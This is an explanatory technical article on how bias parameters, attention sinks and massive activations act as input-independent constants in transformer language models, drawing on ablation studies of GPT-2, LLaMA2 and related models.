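# Bias terms, attention sinks and constant offsets as carriers of language-model behavior

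## What does it mean for part of a model's behavior not to depend on the input?

A language model is a neural network that scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary by how well it would continue a given text. Most of the model's internal state varies with the text. A question about Paris and a question about prime numbers produce different internal states, and research on these models mostly studies such differences. But some parts of the internal state are the same, or nearly the same, for any text. The simplest example is the b in y = Wx + b, the equation for a single layer of a neural network. The layer adds the same b whatever the input x is. Constants like this can keep a network's arithmetic working. They can also make one answer the default when the input gives no reason for another, so whether a chatbot refuses a request may depend partly on a number that is the same for every request.

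### From text to output scores

Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of, typically, tens of thousands. The model then looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers long in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). This vector starts off what researchers call the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have written:

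h = token vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

The layers come in two types. Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at the same position and at every earlier one. A causal mask excludes later positions. The softmax function turns the resulting numbers into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing, and much of the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that draws attention regardless of its meaning.

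Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. They multiply the position's vector by a matrix, apply a non-linear function and multiply the result by a second matrix. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, as *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* notes, so a constant can affect what the model writes only if it changes some logits more than others.

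### Constant offsets

A constant offset is any contribution to an internal state that stays the same across the inputs under consideration. The obvious source is a bias parameter, a learned number or vector that a layer adds regardless of its input, but a model without bias parameters can also have constant offsets if some part of its internal state stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their analysis because a model can always reproduce their effect by keeping one dimension of its state fixed at one. If we append a 1 to the vector x and append b to the matrix W as an extra column, their product is Wx + b.

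The causal mask guarantees one such thing. The first position can attend only to itself, and a softmax over a single number is always 1, so every head's output there is a function of the first token and nothing else. Many models put the same beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text. In those models the first position's state is identical, at every layer, for every prompt. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, point out the odd consequence that later tokens keep reading from a representation that carries no information about the input. (GPT-2's training did not use such a token, so its first state depends on whichever word happens to come first.)

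Every weight matrix W in a model is constant once training ends, but its output Wx still varies with the input x. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model of GPT-2's smallest size without bias parameters and found that three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear map of the state it received. This part of the layer's contribution is not a constant offset, because it changes with that state.

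The words "across the inputs under consideration" carry a lot of weight in the definition. Take any internal quantity a(x), average it over some collection of inputs, and call the average m. Then

a(x) = m + (a(x) − m),

and m is the constant part, for that collection. Choose another collection and m changes. Much work on GPT-2 uses a set of prompts built from 15 sentence templates, in which two people go somewhere, one of them gives or buys something, and the next word should be the other person's name. Within that set, anything the model computes about English grammar, or about a name being due next, hardly varies and so falls into m. Add some computer code to the collection and the same computation becomes part of what varies.

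Three collections, or comparisons, matter for language models, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

- **The same for every input.** Bias parameters are constant in this sense, and so is the state at a fixed beginning-of-sequence token.
- **The same for every chat-formatted input.** Developers turn a base model, trained on a huge body of general text, into a chatbot by further training on text laid out as messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to that company's widely used software library, explains that the messages reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with fixed markers showing where each speaker's turn starts or ends. Two chatbots built on the same base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, use different markers, and either would do drastically worse with the wrong ones. A constant tied to the markers is present in every conversation and absent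 from a plain newspaper article.
- **A fixed difference between a model and its fine-tuned version.** Feed the same text to both and subtract one internal state from the other. If the result is the same vector d for every text, then the fine-tuned state equals the original state plus d. Both states can vary wildly from prompt to prompt while d stays put.

In a chat, the markers that come before any text from the user or the operator have exactly constant states, for the same reason as the beginning-of-sequence token. The markers that open the assistant's reply come after the user's message, and attention can carry the message's content into their states. Those states therefore vary even though the tokens are fixed, and only the part that remains after averaging over many messages counts as a constant offset.

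### Scaffolding and defaults

A constant can matter in two ways. The rest of the computation may rely on it, so that the model fails at everything without it, even though the constant doesn't favor any particular output. Or the constant may set a default, which is what the model does when nothing in the input pushes it another way. For example, if only two continuations are possible and a constant gives one of them a lead of 1.5 in its logit, the softmax gives that continuation about 82 percent of the probability when the input favors neither.

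Removing a constant should show whether it acts as scaffolding for the model's computation or as a default for one decision. Removing scaffolding ruins grammar, arithmetic and factual recall together, while removing a default shifts one decision and leaves those abilities roughly intact. This distinction matters in studies of refusal because a model reduced to gibberish also stops refusing, which would not be evidence that the constant had a specific role in refusal. One vector can also play both roles, steadying the computation along some directions and biasing the output along others.

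Defaults are easiest to trace at the end of the model, where the logits are a linear function of the final normalized state, so adding a fixed vector to that state changes each logit by a fixed amount. A fixed vector added at a middle layer need not have a constant effect on the output. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that every later layer reads the altered state, passes it through normalization and non-linear functions, and writes something different from what it would otherwise have written. The same vector can therefore raise the refusal score on one prompt and barely change it on another, and only experiments on the particular model will show how regular the effect is.

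### Testing whether a constant matters

The first thing to check is variance. Record the quantity on a few hundred varied texts and compare its spread with its average. A low spread shows that the quantity is nearly constant, though not that the model uses it, and so the second step is to intervene. An ablation overwrites an internal quantity while the model runs and measures how much the output suffers. Two versions are important here:

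- zero ablation replaces a(x) by 0;
- mean ablation replaces a(x) by its average m over many inputs.

The *Explainer & Glossary* illustrates why the choice of replacement value matters with an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Setting it to zero moves it about a hundred units, to a value the later layers have never received, and may break the model on every task. Setting it to 101 moves it by at most one unit. If zeroing the activation does great harm and fixing it at 101 does none, the model depends on the activation being around 101 but makes no detectable use of its small movements. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in Meta's LLaMA2-7B, where zeroing just four enormous activations severely damages performance and fixing them at their averages changes almost nothing.

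Most researchers who run ablations want to know which components process the input, and for them this sensitivity is a nuisance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but concedes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and repeats the experiments with averages as a check. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) cite as an advantage of mean ablation that it deletes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserves whatever is constant. That suits a study of one narrow task, but it also means that mean ablation alone can never reveal a constant's importance, because it leaves every constant in place.

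Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that overwriting a component can hurt a model. It can delete information about the input, or it can insert a value that gives later layers false information or puts them in a situation that never arose in training, which they call spoofing. A constant component holds no information about the input, so all the harm from zeroing it must come from spoofing. Li and Janson exclude that harm, which is reasonable because they want to measure how much a component's information contributes. Their measure therefore gives a constant component an importance of exactly zero, even if the model collapses without it.

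Replacing a unit's activation with zero and replacing it with its average sometimes have similar effects. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports both ablations on the one percent of units most involved in grammatical judgments, in several models. The resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The first five have average activations within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two ablations are nearly identical, whereas GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero. For the study of constants, the high correlations show only that the units in those five models had no sizable constant to find, so they don't establish that the choice of method is harmless.

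Both interventions can mislead. If an activation always lies on a circle, its average is the center, a point it never occupies, so mean ablation does damage unrelated to lost information. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. When researchers knock out certain attention heads in GPT-2, later heads change their output and partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that a component did not contribute.

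### A toy refusal score

Suppose a model decides whether to refuse by computing

refusal score = 1.5 + 2 × (harm) − 3 × (known answer)

and refuses whenever the score is positive. Harm is 1 if the request looks harmful and 0 if not; known answer is 1 if the request concerns something the model has information about and 0 if not. The numbers are invented. Four kinds of request are possible:

| Request | Score | Result | Score without the 1.5 | Result |
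|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (neither signal) | 1.5 | refuses | 0 | answers |
| Known answer only | −1.5 | answers | −3 | answers |
| Harm only | 3.5 | refuses | 2 | refuses |
| Both signals | 0.5 | refuses | −1 | answers |

In the neutral case, neither signal is present and the constant alone produces the refusal. Refusing is this model's default, and only a known answer can switch it off. When both signals are present, the −3 and +2 sum to −1, so the model would answer without the constant, which raises the total above zero and makes it refuse. The constant does not change the outcome in the other two cases.

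As expected, the 1.5 has no variance. Zero ablation of it changes two of the four results, and mean ablation changes none, because its mean is 1.5. A researcher who subtracted the neutral score from the harm-only score would get 2 and miss the constant, because it cancels. One who studied only harmful requests would find a constant of 3.5, which includes the 2 from the harm signal.

The toy also hides an assumption, which is that an absent signal contributes exactly zero. Suppose instead that each signal takes the value +1 when present and −1 when absent. The formula

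refusal score = 1.0 + 1 × (harm) − 1.5 × (known answer)

then gives the same four scores as before, so the model behaves identically, but its constant is now 1.0, and taking it away leaves the neutral request at 0.5, still a refusal. Part of what looked like a constant has moved into the signals' "absent" values. In a real network nobody hands the researcher the formula, and the claim that a constant decides the neutral case means little until someone has said what counts as a neutral input and what value each signal takes there.

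## What do explicit bias parameters contribute?

GPT-2 has bias parameters almost everywhere a layer multiplies by a matrix. Each attention layer has separate biases for the queries, keys, values and output. Each feed-forward layer has two, one per matrix, and each normalization step adds a learned vector, the shift, after rescaling. Only the final matrix, which produces the logits, has no bias. In the smallest GPT-2, biases make up about 102,000 of the 124 million parameters, less than 0.1%.

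Many later models have dropped bias parameters. Meta's Llama has no biases in its attention or feed-forward layers, and its normalization method, RMSNorm, rescales without adding a shift. Other models often build on Llama's design. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) counts 47 architectures in Hugging Face's library whose code borrows at least one core block from Llama. Alibaba's Qwen2 added back the query, key and value biases. Qwen3 removed them again and, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), instead normalizes the queries and keys (QK-Norm) to keep training stable. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that QK-Norm works better without those biases, which may be one reason models have dropped them, though ViT-5 is an image model.

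OpenAI's gpt-oss models, by contrast, have many learned biases. The architecture section of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes only one, an extra term in the softmax of each attention head. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes others on the queries, keys and values and in the router, which picks a few of several alternative feed-forward blocks ("experts") for each token. *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, a programmer's walkthrough, also lists biases on the attention output and in the experts.

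| Model family | Query, key and value biases | Feed-forward biases | Shift in normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama | no | no | no |
| Qwen2 | yes | no | no |
| Qwen3 | no | no | no |
| gpt-oss | yes | yes | no |

### The three attention biases

The biases on queries, keys and values look alike in the code but do quite different things. Take one attention head and write its query as q + b_Q, where q is the part computed from the current token's state and b_Q is the query bias. Token j likewise has the key k_j + b_K and the value v_j + b_V. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the score of token j is

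(q + b_Q) · (k_j + b_K) = q · k_j + b_Q · k_j + (q + b_Q) · b_K.

The key bias appears only in the attention-score term (q + b_Q) · b_K, which is the same for every token j. It shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) concludes that the key bias is redundant.

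The query bias survives in the term b_Q · k_j, which depends on the token that receives attention but not on the token that gives it, so the head favors some keys over others whatever the query. If the term adds 3 to the last of the three scores above, they become 2, 1 and 3, and the last token's weight rises from 9 to 67 percent. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) proposes adding a separate score of this type to each token, the same for every query, and interprets it as a gate, since a bonus of b multiplies the token's weight by e^b before the weights are normalized. Although b_Q is constant, its effect varies with the text, because it raises the scores of certain keys and matters only when tokens with those keys are present.

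The value bias passes straight through. Since the attention weights w_j sum to one, the head's output is

Σ w_j (v_j + b_V) = Σ w_j v_j + b_V.

An attention head adds its value bias, b_V, to its output regardless of which tokens it attends to. After the layer multiplies the heads' outputs by its output matrix, the value biases of all its heads sum to a single constant offset, which is added to the residual stream at every position of every text. A layer with an output bias could include this offset in that bias and behave exactly as before.

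Namazifar and colleagues checked the algebra on RoBERTa and BART, two pretrained language models, by overwriting one type of bias throughout the model and feeding in 100 sentences from Wikipedia. Replacing the key biases, even with random numbers between −5 and 5, changed no element of the final hidden states by more than 0.0001, which is rounding error. They also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch with and without key biases and got test losses of 2.9251 and 2.9250, respectively.

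When RoBERTa-large's query biases were replaced with random numbers, its accuracy at labeling film reviews as positive or negative fell from 96 percent to 70 percent. With random value biases it fell to 49 percent, no better than guessing. Namazifar and colleagues take this as support for their view that the value bias matters more than the query bias. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because some of the drop probably comes from disruption by the random numbers rather than from the loss of the learned bias. The ranking did not hold when they set the biases to zero instead. The hidden states of both BART models changed more without query biases than without value biases, and for both RoBERTa models the two effects were of the same order of magnitude.

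The query bias also matters more in some heads than in others. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that tokens in the second half of a text give 56 percent of their attention to the first position, averaged over all heads in most of the model's layers. Setting the query biases to zero lowers this to 25 percent. By contrast, *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of a single GPT-2 head, leaves the query and key biases out of its main analysis because they barely changed the results.

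The redundancy of the key bias holds for models like GPT-2, which add position information to the token vectors before the first layer. Qwen2 and gpt-oss use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key, bias included, by an angle that grows with its position. The score then depends on the distance n between the two tokens, and the key bias contributes

(q + b_Q) · R_n b_K,

where R_n is the rotation for distance n. This differs from token to token, so the softmax no longer removes it. One part of it, b_Q · R_n b_K, depends on nothing but the distance, and gives the head the same preference for certain distances in every text.

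The extra softmax term in gpt-oss changes the result again because it takes some of the attention weight from the real tokens. Raising all the tokens' scores together therefore increases their combined share. The tokens' weights also sum to less than one, so the value bias reaches the output multiplied by a fraction that varies with the input. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* notes the return of attention biases and cites the proof that the key bias is redundant, but neither that result nor the one for the value bias applies unchanged to gpt-oss.

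Biases in feed-forward layers also differ in whether their effect depends on the input. The bias after the second matrix adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. The bias before the non-linear function sets a threshold for each unit, so its effect depends on how close the input brings the unit to that threshold.

### Word frequency in the last bias

The shift in the final normalization step affects the output more directly than any other bias. GPT-2 adds this shift to the normalized state before multiplying by the final matrix, so the shift adds a fixed positive or negative amount to each vocabulary entry's logit. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that these amounts are generally higher for more common words. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation with word frequency in the training text is 0.78.

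To see what the shift does, they ran 5,000 text sequences through four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, an earlier model that fills in masked words. For each model they averaged the predicted probabilities over all positions, with and without the shift, and compared the average with the actual word frequencies. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. (BERT has two further biases near its output, and removing either had a much weaker effect.)

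| Model | Divergence with the shift | Divergence without it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Removing the shift makes common words less probable and rare words more probable. Kobayashi and colleagues then had GPT-2 continue 5,000 ten-word openings while they scaled the shift down. With the shift fully removed, GPT-2 small produced repetitive, ungrammatical text with strings of proper nouns. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human-written text, rose from 19.4 to 65.9. One likely reason is that removing the shift also made punctuation and the end-of-text token less probable, since both are very frequent.

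This case has features of both scaffolding and a default. The shift looks like a default because it favors frequent words when the context leaves the next word open. But the words that hold sentences together are among the most frequent, so removing the shift ruins the grammar.

GPT-2 xl's perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 12.1, and at 70 percent of the normal shift its text was more varied and slightly closer to human writing on MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity. That improvement depended on a sampling method that discards unlikely words. When Kobayashi and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, weakening the shift made every model's text worse.

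The larger models still match word frequencies well without the shift, so something else in them must account for most of the match. Kobayashi and colleagues have not identified it.

### Constant outputs on unfamiliar inputs

Word frequencies are also the best prediction a language model could make if it had to make the same prediction everywhere. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimizes average training loss when the network ignores its input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. The paper claims that networks' outputs move toward this solution as inputs become less like the training data.

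They tested it mostly on image networks, using blurred, noisy or rotated pictures, sketches of familiar objects and photographs from new sources. One test gave a small BERT-like model Amazon reviews from unfamiliar users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The more easily the classifier could distinguish them, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant solution.

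Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to biases making up a growing share of the result in the later layers. On unfamiliar images, the Wx part of Wx + b shrank in those layers because less of x lay along the directions that W amplifies, but the biases did not shrink. When the researchers set the representation at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases determined the output, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. Similarly, the 1.5 in the toy refusal score alone determined the score when both input signals were absent.

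The drift's usefulness depends on the constant answer. In one experiment, a network could either label a picture with one of ten classes or abstain. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. Any fixed label is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, and the best constant policy is to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more and more often as the pictures got noisier, though its training data had no noisy pictures. A standard classifier, whose training data never had "abstain" as the right answer, almost never abstained.

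Some unfamiliar inputs are exceptions and activate the network strongly. Images designed to fool a handwritten-digit classifier produced larger internal representations than normal and pushed the output away from the constant. The same happened when Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs for a network that estimates age, possibly because the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

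The measurements show that the biases alone produce roughly the constant answer, but they don't show that biases are necessary. A network trained without them might reach the same answer some other way. Large language models also differ from the tested networks because they normalize the residual stream before each layer, so a weak signal can regain its size. Small image networks with normalization layers showed the same trend in Kang and colleagues' tests, which is encouraging, but those networks are very different from a chatbot answering an odd question.

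### Training only the biases

If biases hold defaults, then changing them should change behavior. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) gave the first broad demonstration of this for pretrained language models, though earlier researchers had done similar things with image networks and with the output biases of translation systems. Ben-Zaken and colleagues froze all the weight matrices of BERT and trained only its biases, which are less than 0.1 percent of the parameters, plus the small classification layer that each new task needs.

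On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT base averaged 82.4 with only its biases trained and 82.3 with all its parameters trained. Training only the classification layer gave 62.1, so the biases account for most of the improvement. Training a random selection of the same number of parameters gave 78.5, so the choice of parameters also mattered. Full training did better on the tasks with the most data, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 83.5 against 81.4 for biases alone.

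The key biases did not change during training, as expected for BERT, where they cannot affect the loss. The query biases and those before the non-linear function in the feed-forward layers changed most, and training just these two groups still gave an average of 81.1. Both groups change how the model responds to its input, through attention preferences and thresholds, so BitFit's success doesn't mean that each task needed only a constant added to the output.

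Ben-Zaken and colleagues take the result as evidence that fine-tuning mostly exposes abilities the model already has. The result is consistent with that view, but a hundred thousand trainable parameters spread over every layer can do more than select among existing abilities. The method can also be applied to models built without biases. *BEFT* (2025), a follow-up that selects which type of attention bias to train, describes adding biases manually to Llama-like models. Other researchers have since used bias-only training for reasoning problems.

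### Deleting the parameters does not delete the constants

Leaving biases out of an architecture removes the easiest way to store a constant, but training can still produce one elsewhere. Even within GPT-2, one bias can have the same effect as another. The query matrix turns the shift from the normalization step before an attention layer into a fixed vector added to every query. This vector acts as a query bias, and it remains when b_Q is set to zero.

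Llama and Qwen3 have neither kind of bias. A layer without biases maps a zero vector to zero, so in principle such a model has no default output. In practice the residual stream is never zero, and a coordinate that stays near the same value on every input can replace a bias, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. Training still pushes the model to develop such a coordinate, because giving common words higher probability lowers the next-token prediction loss whether or not the model has a parameter set aside for it.

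Ran-Milo and colleagues point to direct evidence that standing preferences survive without explicit bias parameters. In GPT-2, the query bias is a necessary part of the mechanism that concentrates attention on the first position, but many architectures without a query bias show the same concentration.

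## How do models without bias parameters create constants of their own?

LLaMA2-7B has no bias parameters, yet a few very large values appear in its residual stream on almost every text and barely change from one text to the next. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the first full account of these values, which they call massive activations. They loosely define a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In the model's middle layers, each token's state has 4,096 coordinates with a median magnitude of about 0.2. A short sentence contains about 40,000 values, and in one example four of them had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Massive activations in this model occur only at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

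### Zeroing four numbers

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation averaged 2,557 over 100 long texts, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 percent of the average. An activation of median size averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation of the largest activation was only 1.1 percent of its average.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then overwrote the massive activations once, where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured average accuracy on five question-answering tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

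| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 5.47 | 71.94% | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | infinite | 37.50% | 5,729 |
| Set to their averages | 68.94% | 5.47 | 71.92% | 4.88 |

Three of the tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 40 percent. Both models scored slightly below that when their massive activations were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations didn't lower their scores. Fixing the massive activations at their averages barely lowered the scores, so the later layers depend on the constant itself.

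Massive activations are distinct from outlier features, which are coordinates that are fairly large on many tokens in language models. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them is a coordinate with massive activations.

Models differ in which tokens carry the massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token does. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, punctuation marks and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", also carry them. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that these are good places to store a constant, because overwriting the state of "of" loses less information than overwriting the state of "Paris". The first token is also useful because every later token can attend to it.

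GPT-2 is on the list even though it has many bias parameters, so a lack of them cannot be the whole cause. One likely reason biases are not enough is that each adds the same vector at every position, so it cannot make one token's state different from all the others, as a massive activation does.

### An amplifier for one direction

A different group, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the massive activations arise. LLaMA2-7B has 32 blocks, each an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer of the second block writes the massive activations in a single step. They persist because layers only add to the residual stream, and the layers between the second block's and the 31st block's feed-forward layers change the affected coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The feed-forward layer of the 31st block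 then cancels the massive activations by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, with the massive activations appearing in the seventh of its 36 blocks.

To see how one layer can produce such a jump, we need the formula for Llama's feed-forward layers, which have three weight matrices instead of the usual two. Call the normalized input x. Each hidden unit i computes two dot products with it, g_i · x and u_i · x, applies a function called SiLU to the first, and multiplies the results. The third matrix, D, combines the hidden units, so the layer adds this amount to coordinate k of the residual stream:

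y_k = Σ_i D_ki × SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x).

SiLU(z) equals z / (1 + e^−z). For large positive z this is close to z, and for large negative z it is close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that for tokens with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged. If we replace SiLU(z) by z, the output becomes a quadratic function of the input:

y_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki (g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀ S_k x,

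where S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. For most coordinates, no eigenvalue of S_k stands out. For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If s is the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then

y_k ≈ λ (s · x)².

Normalization has already given x a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. If θ is the angle between x and s, then s · x = √d cos θ, and therefore

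y_k ≈ λ d cos² θ.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues' last line instead reads λ √d cos θ, without the square. This seems to be a misprint, since the line before it has the square, but the difference is large. In 4,096 dimensions, an input in a random direction has a cos² θ of about 1/4,096, so y_k is about λ. A perfectly aligned input gives 4,096λ with the square but would give only 64λ without it. The squared response lets the layer raise a few tokens by a factor of thousands while barely changing most tokens.

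The formula gives the same output for x and −x, but the real layer amplifies only x. For −x, the inputs to SiLU are large and negative, which shuts off the hidden units that do the amplifying.

The affected coordinates all have nearly the same trigger direction s, so they jump together, in fixed proportions set by their eigenvalues. The four values from LLaMA2-7B fit this if the two larger ones belong to one token and the two smaller ones to another. The ratio of 2,622 to 1,547 is 1.69, and the ratio of 802 to 477 is 1.68.

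A single entry of D can provide much of the amplifier's strength. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA2-7B. The massive activation shrank by 75 percent, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 percent. Removing 7,000 other weights, chosen for their size, lowered that average by less than one point. Some of those weights were larger than the critical one, so the critical weight's position matters more than its size. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports the same contrast in two sizes of OLMo, an openly documented model.

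After Yu and colleagues removed the weight, restoring the massive activation by hand recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The weight writes to the same coordinate on every token, so the loss of its smaller contributions on other tokens presumably explains some of the remaining drop.

The gated design makes the jump more efficient, but models can reach large activations without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward layers. The largest activation reached 3,818 with the standard gated design and 3,369 with an older design that has no gate. Models with purely linear feed-forward layers, or with attention layers only, still reached 688 and 637, building up the values gradually over many layers.

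### Why almost any first token triggers it

Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every entry of each model's vocabulary in first position and checked for massive activations. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the entries produced them. The same entries rarely did so later in a text, so the activations depend on the position rather than the word.

The first token can attend only to itself, so at that position the whole attention layer multiplies the token's normalized state by one fixed matrix. In trained models, this matrix moves the state toward the trigger direction s, which activates the amplifier.

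A fixed matrix cannot move every possible vector toward s, because if it moves x toward s, it moves −x away from s. The token vectors must therefore share something that the matrix responds to. The exceptions are consistent with this, since they are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their vectors have stayed close to their random initial values.

A full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so its state must approach s in a different way from the first token's. The normalization step makes the full stop's vector larger than those of other tokens, because the vector is nearly parallel to the step's learned scaling. As a result, many heads in the early blocks attend mostly from the full stop to itself, whatever the preceding text. Those heads then apply nearly the same fixed matrices as at the first token, and the full stop's state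 moves toward s too. This doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B has massive activations. Later ones may attend to the first instead of to themselves.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested the role of self-attention directly by changing the causal mask in LLaMA2-7B so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself. They left the other tokens' attention alone. The token at index 10 immediately became an attention sink, as the first token normally does. The same change had the same effect in Llama-3-8B.

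Li and colleagues explain the effect through averaging. An ordinary token's attention output is an average of many value vectors, and such averages all lie fairly close to the overall mean. The first token's output is a single value vector, which can lie much further away. To check this, they took the attention output o of the token at index 10 and stretched it away from the mean μ, replacing it with

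μ + λ(o − μ),

where λ is now just a chosen factor greater than 1. With a large enough factor, the token became a sink. Multiplying o itself by the same factor did not have this effect, so a large output alone is not enough.

Their account also covers texts that repeat a single word. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so a repeated token stays as far from the mean as a first token does. Other researchers had already found massive activations on repeated tokens.

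A first token's distance from the mean does not determine its direction. Two first tokens could lie far from the mean on opposite sides, and only one of them would be close to the trigger direction. Li and colleagues found that first tokens line up with the weights of one particular hidden unit, but their argument about averaging does not predict which way the tokens should point. The fixed matrix in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' account can explain the direction, so the two explanations are compatible. Together they imply that the first token's state varies more between texts than any later token's just before the amplifier, yet is nearly constant just after it.

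### From a huge number to a fixed vector

The amplifier fixes only a few coordinates. The rest of the first token's state still depends on which word it is, but the next normalization step removes most of that difference. Take the four values from LLaMA2-7B again and suppose that each pair belongs to one token. Normalization rescales each state to a length of √4096 = 64. If we ignore signs and the learned scaling, the result is:

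| | Massive activations before | Massive activations after | A coordinate of 0.2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.004 |
| The other token | 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.014 |

One token's massive activations are more than three times as large as the other's, but normalization makes the two states almost identical. It shrinks all the coordinates that could distinguish a full stop from the word "Summer" to nearly nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the states of such tokens vary before the amplifier, but their cosine similarity approaches 1 after it. Normalization also makes the 5.5 percent spread in the largest activation harmless, because if both massive activations rise by 5 percent, it divides the increase out.

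The next layer multiplies this sparse vector by its own weight matrices, which gives a nearly constant key and value at that token. Many attention heads attend to this key by default. The token therefore plays the same role as the coordinate that always equals 1 described by Elhage and colleagues. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call massive activations implicit parameters for this reason.

It makes sense that a late layer cancels the massive activations. If they remained, the final normalization would shrink the rest of the first token's activations, and the model would predict nearly the same second word whatever the first word was. Training penalizes that because the second word is one of the words the model has to predict.

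### Where the accounts agree and differ

Several groups have now examined the same feed-forward layer in LLaMA2-7B with different methods. One is Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, who looked for a single coordinate in the layer's input that switches the amplifier on. The locations fit together closely:

| Study | Object of interest | Location in LLaMA2-7B |
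|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | massive activations | coordinates 1415 and 2533 |
| Yu and colleagues | one critical weight | from hidden unit 7890 to coordinate 2533 |
| Li and colleagues | one critical hidden unit | hidden unit 7890 |
| Mao and colleagues | switch and main hidden units | input coordinate 310; hidden units 7890 and 10411 |

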